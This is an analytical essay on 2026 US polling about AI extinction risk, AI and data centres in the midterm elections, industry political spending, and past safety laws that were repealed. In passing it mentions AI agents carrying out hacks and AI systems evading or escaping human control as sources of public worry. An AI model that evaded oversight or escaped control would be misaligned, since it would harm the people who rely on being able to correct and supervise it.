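| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | How great a risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | "High risk" | 33% |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate risk, significant risk or almost certain | 63% |
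| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, late September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

Most of the 46-point spread comes from which answers each headline figure includes. If we count only the stronger answers, Politico's figure falls to 37% (17% "almost certain" and 20% "significant") and Quinnipiac's to 38% ("very concerned"). The four results then range from 27% to 38%.

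Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to express concern. "Could potentially" refers only to a possibility, and humanity could survive a threat to its existence. People can also be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, just as someone can think a house fire very unlikely and still buy a smoke alarm. "Likely" is the strictest test of the four, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well call that a high risk but wouldn't call it likely.

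Wording may not explain all of the remaining gap between 27% and the later figures. The Argument polled registered voters before the insiders' warnings in September, while the others polled all adults during or after them. Because the question, population and date all differed, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects growing fear.

News reports also distort poll results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stated that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. Another 37% chose something worse, bringing the total to 63%. The headline could equally have been that 63% did *not* see a significant risk, since only 37% did.

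The gap between parties also depends on the cut-off for counting someone as concerned. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk.

Polls suggest that roughly a third of Americans regard extinction from AI as a serious danger and that a majority do not rule it out. The first figure is the better guide to how many people might care enough to act, but asking people how important the issue is to them would be better still.

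### What holds up when the question changes

Roser compared five probability surveys that asked Americans for their general view of AI. In all five, more people answered negatively than positively. The table shows four of the surveys. The fifth, by Gallup, also offered a middle answer, and only 9% of respondents answered positively.

| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
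|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | None | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | None | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones whether or not a poll offers a middle option, but the size of the gap depends heavily on that option. The direction of the gap is therefore a much firmer finding than any single percentage.

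Even so, Roser's title is overstated. In the same ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, according to The Pulse of NH. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. Americans are negative about AI's effect on society and daily life in general, but not about every use of it.

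Pew has the longest comparable series.

| Pew Research Center survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and the summer of 2023. Pew reworded the question after 2021, but the results before and after were almost identical, so the new wording cannot explain the jump. Since 2023, the results have moved only within the margin of error.

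This seems to clash with polling by Fox News, in which 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. A likely reason is that Pew's question records which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times. A new wave of concern would therefore be easy to miss in Pew's series, and quoting only the first and last figures would suggest a steady shift that never occurred.

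### Support for rules that have a price

Support for specific rules matters more to a law's survival than the public's general mood. That support tends to shrink when a poll question mentions the rule's cost or alternatives to it.

Quinnipiac's September figure of 86% for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" may only look like an exception, since slower development could have sounded like a benefit to most people. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow.

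Asking about losing ground to China is a better test. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 80% chose careful development. Yet most people in the September CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. Those wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough. The poll doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

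Asking people to rate goals separately has the same weakness, because they can call every goal important without having to choose between them. In one such poll, according to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Most also put a high value on economic growth and on limiting environmental harm.

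The effect of offering alternatives is clearest in polls about a pause. The policies in the table differ, but each would stop work on more powerful AI, at least for a time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's poll *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) on its website.

| Poll | What people could choose instead | Support for stopping |
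|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Nothing: people rated each policy separately | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation of AI systems | 63% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Continuing development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety measures | 21% |

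The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same voters and concern the same temporary ban. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Most of the ban's supporters apparently wanted some control over AI and chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation. Similarly, 47% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll chose slowing down when they had that option.

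Opponents of a law usually offer a milder rule, so a pause would last only if its supporters kept preferring it to the milder alternative. This evidence suggests that a pause would be vulnerable, while mandatory testing or safety standards would start from a much stronger position. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, so support for binding rules doesn't depend on comparing them with no rules.

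### Polls from advocacy groups

Much of the detailed polling on AI policy comes from groups that want a particular result. Their polls can still be useful because they include questions on specific proposals that news organisations rarely cover. A reader can start assessing these polls by reading the full questionnaire.

For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and included developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users among its examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The result is very weak evidence of how dangerous people think AI is, because the examples all encourage a yes and even an enthusiast might agree that AI "could be used" dangerously.

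The AI Policy Institute was more careful. It published its questions in full, reported that the ban lost to milder rules, and gave the case for and against many proposals. But it also writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", and its *AI Toplines* (2026) does not support this claim for the best-known question, in which 78% chose "regulatory guardrails" and 8% chose "no regulation". The guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, and neither option includes an argument against it.

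People seem to support a proposal less when a poll presents arguments for and against it. Seven proposals presented this way got 55% to 71% support, while 82% to 86% of people agreed with three statements about human control that came without arguments. The format may not explain the whole gap, because an "off switch" may be more popular than a new testing regime. One of the three statements also combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, so people who accepted only the first had no good way to answer.

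In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Bryson Gillette gave people a long description of superhuman AI before asking about it. The description included many researchers' view that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". But most Americans have never read anything like it, so the poll measured what people think after a briefing.

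Briefing people before polling them is a respectable way to measure informed opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), for example, explains AI policy options to people before asking for their opinion. Such a survey can show how voters might react after a long public debate, but it shouldn't be quoted as what they think now. An election campaign is also unlikely to brief them as impartially.

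The Future of Life Institute's poll also had people rate each approach separately. Among those who scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do, the three most popular approaches included both an immediate pause and regulation "like software". Few governments regulate ordinary software heavily, so it's hard to tell from these ratings what this group would want legislators to do.

The most informative results in an advocacy poll are often the differences between answers to its questions. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could instead choose data centres whose AI systems were subject to safety rules. The sample may be skewed, but the same people answered both questions, so the drop is more reliable than either percentage.

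### Other countries

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 32 countries. A majority of Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. They were more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about AI's effect on jobs and online disinformation, and they were the most likely to expect it to harm their national economy.

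American workers were nevertheless less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. This fits the ABC/Post/Ipsos result, in which people rated AI's effect on society worse than its effect on themselves. American workers were also less likely to say AI had saved them time at work, at 49% compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

Comparisons between countries need more caution than comparisons within one. A translated word such as "nervous" may be stronger in one language than in another, and people in some cultures agree with survey statements more readily. Ipsos also interviews mostly online, which in poorer countries tends to leave out rural and less educated people.

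Language is less of a problem when comparing Canada, Australia, Britain and the United States. Ipsos found that people in all four were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most of the countries surveyed. The four countries have different governments and party systems, so American party politics cannot fully explain American pessimism.

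## When concern about AI moves votes

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, but a politician can still lose votes by supporting such rules. Suppose 700 of a district's 1,000 voters favour a safety law and 300 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch candidates over the law, backing it gains 7 votes and loses 15. Organised interests make the imbalance worse. An industry that expects a law to be expensive will pay for lobbyists and advertising, while few people who mildly favour the law will give up an evening to support it.

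How much an issue affects votes can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Before the national right to abortion ended in 2022, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. A politician who expects a similar shift on AI has a reason to act early.

### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Estimates of how many voters cared about AI in the US elections of 3 November 2026 range from 6% to 56%, largely because pollsters asked in different ways. In The Argument's June poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Pew Research Center (2026) had registered voters rate 16 issues one by one about a month before the election, and 44% called AI very important to their vote. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another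 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

Voters who rate issues separately don't have to choose between them. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. When people can choose only two issues, the percentages add up to at most 200%, and 16 equally popular issues would get 12.5% each. The same voters could therefore produce both Pew's 44% and The Argument's 6%.

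To compare AI with the economy within the same poll, the table also includes an AP-NORC poll from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and a Gallup poll described both in that article and in UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's exit poll results, and Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian report, describes a Pew question that people answered in their own words.

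| Poll | What people did | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, September–October | Rated each issue "very important" or not | 44% | 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important | 35% | 85% |
| Gallup, October | Rated each issue "extremely important" or not | 30% (data centre construction) | 50% |
| Pew, open question | Said what they most wanted candidates to discuss | At most 9% | 29% |
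| CNN exit poll, November | Chose one issue | No figure | 39% |

AI ranked eleventh of Pew's 16 issues. In Gallup's poll, data centre construction was one point above climate change, which ranked last of 11 issues. The six answers reported from CNN's poll add up to 100%, so either AI wasn't an option or almost no one chose it.

Voters readily call an issue a "major factor", so the NBC figure of 56% is less of an exception than it looks. About nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption, CBS News (2026) reported. The NBC question may also have covered more than AI. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the 56% as covering AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been thinking only of their electricity bills.

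Even a voter who cares about an issue may not change sides over it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. AI was probably the deciding issue for only a small share of voters, though a small share can swing a close race. The Argument's 6% figure predates the September warnings and may now be too low.

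### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

In Pew's survey, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Part of that 20-point gap reflects Democratic voters' stronger feelings about the election as a whole. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of Democratic voters were extremely motivated to vote, compared with 46% of Republican voters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Across all the issues Pew asked about, Democratic ratings were about 13 points higher on average, and eight other issues divided the two groups more than AI did.

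Supporters of different parties seem less divided in their beliefs about extinction than in their priorities, at least in the Politico poll, although the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found a gap in beliefs almost as wide. Partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to hold different views, has begun on AI but has not gone very far.

Climate change shows how far an issue can divide voters by party. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup nearly the same answers about whether global warming had begun, but by 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. In those years Democrats such as Al Gore championed the issue, while many Republican politicians and conservative groups questioned the science. Zaller's account of elite cues predicts this result, because attentive voters follow the leaders of their own side. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican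 voters called environment and climate policy very important. When an issue is this divided, a new government can please its own voters by undoing existing policy, as several did with carbon pricing.

American politicians now send similar partisan cues about AI. President Trump has called extinction fears a hoax and promoted data centres, while many Democrats campaigned against the industry. AI could also become part of the older partisan dispute over the environment. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, with most of the increase among Democrats.

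But Republican voters have not followed Trump on data centres. Pew found that 44% of them disliked leaders who supported building one nearby and only 14% liked such leaders. The remaining 42% had no feeling either way and are presumably the easiest for either party to win over.

### How long the attention may last

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the American environmental movement as his main example. At first a problem worries experts but few others. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that something can be done. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, or turn to a newer problem. After that the issue gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes set up during the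 alarm often survive and continue to have some effect.

If the warnings of September 2026 follow the cycle, attention will fall well before the presidential election of 2028, even if people still tell pollsters they are just as worried. Support for slowing AI will also weaken once voters realize what they would have to give up. Advocates would then have only a short time to get laws passed, but those laws may outlast the attention that produced them.

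Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if most people did not suffer from it, many benefited from its causes, and it was no longer exciting. Loss of control over AI meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third for some time, because each new hack by an AI agent gives the press another story. Downs's cycle has no timetable, so slow fading would not refute it. It is therefore more useful as a warning that concern may fade than as a forecast.

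Downs expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone, and could be blamed on a small group of rich and powerful people. Few Americans will ever see an AI system escape control, but many can see a data centre and name the billionaire behind it.

### Data centres

Companies train and run AI systems in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, says that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed a data centre in their own community.

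The November elections turned that opposition into law in dozens of places. Trackers disagree on the total, but by one widely used count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 87% of voters in Perry approved restrictions. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

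Some of these rules may be hard to undo. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans the most water-intensive data centres for ten years and that only another public vote can reverse. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution in 2027. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000.

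It is harder to tell whether data centres decided who won office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and beat Governor Greg Abbott. The most systematic evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics.

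That link could run the other way, since people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres. Trump's approval rating had also fallen to 30% in Pew's polling, and Democrats would have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, an Ohio professor whose poll found majority opposition to data centres, cautions against assuming a direct link between the ballot measures and the candidates' results.

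Governor Abbott's behaviour before the election is better evidence that the issue mattered politically. In 2025 Abbott wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, facing a backlash, Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. An automatic system kept issuing some permits until the state shut it down, and Hinojosa attacked the pause as "in name only". The threat of losing votes changed Abbott's position before the election, though it did not change the result.

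### The wrong target, or the start of a coalition

Few of these voters were trying to prevent a catastrophe. When people were asked in the August survey why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Angela Huffman, who organised opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, objects to how the industry treats local communities, not to AI itself.

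Some people who fear catastrophic risk think local opposition to data centres has the wrong target. A zoning rule controls where a building goes but not what a company trains inside it. Developers can move to another state or abroad. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions Google's announcement of a $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia. Developers can also meet the neighbours' demands without making any model safer. After the elections, an industry group called Infrastructure for America pledged more openness, investment in communities and less strain on local power and water. If residents accepted that offer, the movement would lose its force and AI companies would have conceded nothing on testing or oversight.

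Leicht expects popular movements to drift towards easier causes, and worries in Transformer that a movement about AI would stop campaigning on extinction risk. Even if it did, enough local bans on data centres would make computing power scarcer and so delay more capable systems, which partly answers the worry. But data centre projects in Ohio that already have permits will largely go ahead, so any delay would come late.

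One argument for a coalition is that few people will protest over extinction risk alone. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries chiefly about extinction, argues in Transformer for taking "side roads", meaning issues people already care about, including their children and data centres. A 2025 poll cited there put existential risk last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, so measures against it may only become law alongside more popular causes.

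CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the buildings a "convenient proxy" for larger disputes about the economy. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell sharply once people could choose data centres with safety rules, so some opponents would apparently accept a safety law instead of a ban.

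Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio wants no more data centres built anywhere, and dismissed even the conditional moratorium that Ohio's incoming governor proposed as "political doublespeak". An ally like him could help defeat the industry and then oppose a law that let companies build if they tested their models.

Data centre campaigners have made it politically risky to ignore AI, which safety researchers had not managed to do in a decade. It is not yet clear whether they will also campaign for rules on AI models. If their movement mainly helps Democrats win, Republican leaders will have a reason to oppose its later demands.

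### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees, both with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on the elections. The figures come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the donor details come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
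|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate says little about its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

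Its best-known victory came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. The side with less money won, so the race is poor evidence that spending decides elections. Other legislators may still have learned from it that sponsoring an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attack advertising.

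The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations from two backers. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would give no more. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with Public First's help.

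Both networks preferred contests that few voters follow. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis of federal filings by The Intercept, summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, but The Intercept's explanation is that the networks cut back once they saw how the public felt about AI. Under either explanation, the pattern fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

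Candidates in the general election also found it useful to talk about the subject themselves. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that by early September campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, and that both parties presented the centres as the enemy. Pro-industry groups did enter a prominent autumn race in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million to save Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, Byron Donalds accepted more than $2 million in supportive advertising from Leading the Future, won the governorship, and supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

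The industry can get much of what it wants without a majority in Congress, because a federal safety law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, while opponents need to block it at only one of those steps. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The group plans to spend again in 2028, when fewer voters will be following the issue if Downs was right.

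## Safety measures that experts backed and the public rejected

The voters who banned data centres in November 2026 added restrictions, but voters and legislators also remove them, including ones that save lives. In the United States, a rule requiring cars to have a device that made drivers wear seat belts lasted about a year, and more than half the states repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws soon after Congress let them. Two states have banned adding fluoride to public drinking water, even though it protects children's teeth, and the nuclear waste site that Congress picked in 1987 has never opened.

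A common explanation is that such measures burden everyone slightly every day, while their benefit is accidents that don't happen, so nobody organises to defend them. This fits the seat-belt device very well but the other three cases only partly.

### A car that would not start

New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, wanted air bags or automatic belts, which protect people without any effort on their part. When technical and political problems delayed these, NHTSA ordered carmakers to equip cars built from August 1973 with a stopgap called an ignition interlock.

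A sensor detected whether someone was in a front seat, and the engine would not start unless that person pulled out or latched the belt after sitting down. The order mattered because drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind them. A buzzer also sounded if anyone unbuckled during the trip.

At first the interlock increased seat belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study at 138 sites in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and light. A second study, in 19 cities, found rates of 67% and about 28%. The 1974 cars were newer, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, since belt use had barely differed between the 1972 and 1973 models.

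Motorists hated the seat-belt interlock. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reports that angry letters from constituents persuaded the House of Representatives to vote against the requirement by 339 to 49. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that it added $100 to the price of a car, and argued that people in a free society should be able to take their chances. In October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

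People had resented the interlock rule for only a year, but the resulting ban left NHTSA with less power than before for 38 years. NHTSA's own test soon showed that the permitted eight-second reminder had almost no effect. Among people driving rental cars, 13.1% buckled up with the reminder and 12.8% without it. In 1999, NHTSA refused a petition for stronger reminders because it had no authority to require them, and Congress did not relax the restriction until 2012.

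Poor design explains much of the failure. NHTSA had tested the interlock in only one study, using rental cars, before requiring it. In that study, a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a device in their own car, and the interlock did not raise belt use significantly more than a buzzer did. It also stopped people from idling the engine or creeping along a driveway without a belt. Owners could easily get around it because NHTSA, as it told a member of Congress in 1974, could not stop companies from selling them devices to defeat it. According to Automotive Fleet, many owners later disconnected theirs. Some of the gain would therefore have disappeared even if Congress had done nothing.

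### Why belt laws survived

Seat belt laws demand the same small effort on every trip, but they spread across the country a decade later and stayed. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the secretary of transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts. She offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers then founded a group called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied heavily for those laws. By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had belt laws, and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%, according to the Transportation Research Board. The states missed Dole's target, so the requirement for carmakers went ahead, but the belt laws remained.

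Daily inconvenience therefore can't be enough to make a safety rule fail. The belt laws had an industry behind them, at least until they passed. They were also more lenient than the interlock, which penalised every unbelted driver at every start. In most states, the police could ticket someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another reason. This leniency meant lower belt use. In 2002, use was 80% in states where the police could stop a driver for the belt alone and 69% in the others. Belts had also become more comfortable by the 1980s, and there is no good way to separate the effects of industry support, leniency and comfort.

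Britain was slower to adopt a seat belt law. Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, counts ten attempts to pass one between 1973 and 1981, during which opponents called it "nannying". The law took effect in 1983 and is no longer controversial. Weston suggests that a decade of repeated debate, which American drivers did not have before the interlock, helped by making the law seem inevitable.

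### Motorcycle helmets

A helmet absorbs the force of a blow to the head, the leading cause of death in motorcycle crashes. Teoh's *Motorcycles* cites studies that found helmets reduce the risk of death by 37% to 42%. Few experts doubted that helmets worked, but American states adopted helmet laws largely to keep federal money. A 1966 law let the federal government withhold a tenth of a state's highway construction funds, and all its highway safety funds, if the state didn't meet federal safety standards. One of those standards required motorcyclists to wear helmets. By 1975, 47 states had complied.

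That year the secretary of transportation began proceedings against the other three, California, Illinois and Utah. Congress responded in 1976 by taking away the secretary's power to penalise states that did not require helmets for adults. Livingston's *A Case for Helmet Use* reports that by 1979, 27 states had either repealed their laws or limited them to riders under 18. Members of Congress had apparently assumed that the states would keep laws that had already shown their value.

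Researchers watched riders on the road before and after repeal, and the drop in helmet use was large.

| Share of riders wearing helmets | Law covering all riders | No such law |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Kansas and South Dakota, 1976–78 | Close to 100% | About 60% |
| Riders in crashes, same states | About 94% | 40–50% |
| National observations, 2023 | 94% | 72% |

Motorcyclist deaths rose 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. Some of that increase came from motorcycles becoming more popular, so later changes in single states are better evidence. Teoh reports that deaths rose by 50% in Kentucky and 100% in Louisiana after helmet law repeals in the late 1990s, and fell by 37% in California after a new law in 1992. In Michigan, which weakened its law in 2012, head injuries increased but deaths did not change significantly. Teoh estimates that from 1976 to 2022, lower helmet use in states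 without full laws caused more than 22,000 deaths, about 11% of all motorcyclist deaths.

Most people supported the motorcycle helmet laws. *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation* (Lynn, 1978) found that 92% of non-riders and 81% of riders in Virginia favoured the state's helmet law. Most riders in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Missouri also favoured a law, but in Utah only 29% of riders wanted helmets to be compulsory at all speeds.

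Lynn asked highway safety officials in the states that had repealed their laws what had happened, and all of them mentioned the lobbying. Riders' groups, most often one called ABATE, packed committee hearings, wrote letters, visited legislators and held large demonstrations. They also submitted home-made research, including a claim that helmets caused calluses on the ears that could turn cancerous. Officials told Lynn that legislators did not believe these studies but had no time to check them, and so became less sure of the real research. Safety officials had an obvious reason to blame lobbyists for a defeat, but the polls support their main point that legislators were not following the majority.

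Helmet laws are a clear example of an issue public influencing policy. The people who wanted the laws repealed cared enough to ride to the state capitol, while the non-riders who approved of them had little reason to think about them. Federal money had made the problem worse because it led most states to pass their laws without having to build local support. Once the money was no longer at risk, hardly anyone had a strong reason to defend the laws.

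The riders mainly objected to being forced by law to wear helmets, and more safety data would not have answered that objection. According to *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*, the American Motorcyclist Association backed legal challenges to helmet laws even though it requires helmets in the races it sanctions.

Britain had similar objectors, but its 1973 law making helmets compulsory is still in force. About 13 members of Parliament protested against it, and some riders refused to pay their fines. Weston points out that few politicians and voters rode motorcycles, and that politicians could describe riders as youngsters in need of protection. The law probably also lasted because British objectors had to win over a national parliament, while American riders could lobby the states one at a time.

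American helmet laws remained vulnerable to repeal even after decades in force. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 2003, after 35 years, as Cherry (2010) recounts in *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. Texas has twice adopted a full helmet law and later weakened it. Today only 17 states and the District of Columbia require all riders to wear helmets.

### Fluoride in drinking water

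Fluoride strengthens tooth enamel against acid, and American towns began adding it to their water in 1945. The recommended dose is 0.7 milligrams per litre, or about three drops in a 55-gallon barrel. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention credits fluoridation with reducing tooth decay by 25%. The benefit is probably smaller now than in the early decades, because most people use fluoride toothpaste. A 2024 Cochrane review of the medical evidence found only a slight effect in recent studies.

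Opponents of fluoridation used to argue mainly about freedom and, in the 1950s, communist plots, but now they can also cite some science. In 2024 the federal National Toxicology Program linked fluoride levels at least double the recommended dose to lower IQ in children. Evidence of harm at the level Americans usually drink is much weaker. Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky House committee approves another effort to make water fluoridation optional* (2026) mentions a later study in which children who drank water with typical US fluoride levels did better on cognitive tests than children whose water had none.

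Fluoridation has done badly when voters decide directly. It lost more local referendums than it won in the 1950s and 1960s, and Portland, Oregon, rejected it for the fourth time in 2013. About 66% of voters in seven Maine towns chose to end it in 2016, according to an opponents' newsletter, Food Consumer's *Election Day Fluoridation Results, New Interviews, & November's Teleconference* (2016).

Even so, about 63% of Americans live in places with the recommended level of fluoride in their water, according to figures in *Oral Fluoride and Community Water Fluoridation Access Among Children* (2026). Referendums are a skewed sample of public opinion because they tend to happen where opponents have already collected signatures. Elsewhere, councils, health boards or state laws settle the matter, and most residents never think about it.

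Legal rules can also protect fluoridation from a local majority. In Massachusetts, residents can force a referendum within 90 days of an order to fluoridate, but a town that wants to stop later needs permission from the state legislature. Somerset, which had fluoridated its water since 1968, voted in May 2025 to stop. The town's request then stalled in the state House, according to *A Massachusetts Town Voted to End Water Fluoridation* (2026) in The Defender, which opposes fluoridation.

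A small crowd may be enough to overturn a safety measure when a council can decide alone. Pagel's *Activists Persuade a Small Town in Wisconsin to Stop Adding Fluoride* describes a meeting in Two Rivers, a town of about 11,000. Pagel works for MAHA Action, a campaign group allied with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a critic of fluoridation. Supporters received an alert on the day of the vote, and more than 50 residents turned up. Only one spoke for fluoride, and the council voted 7–2 to end fluoridation.

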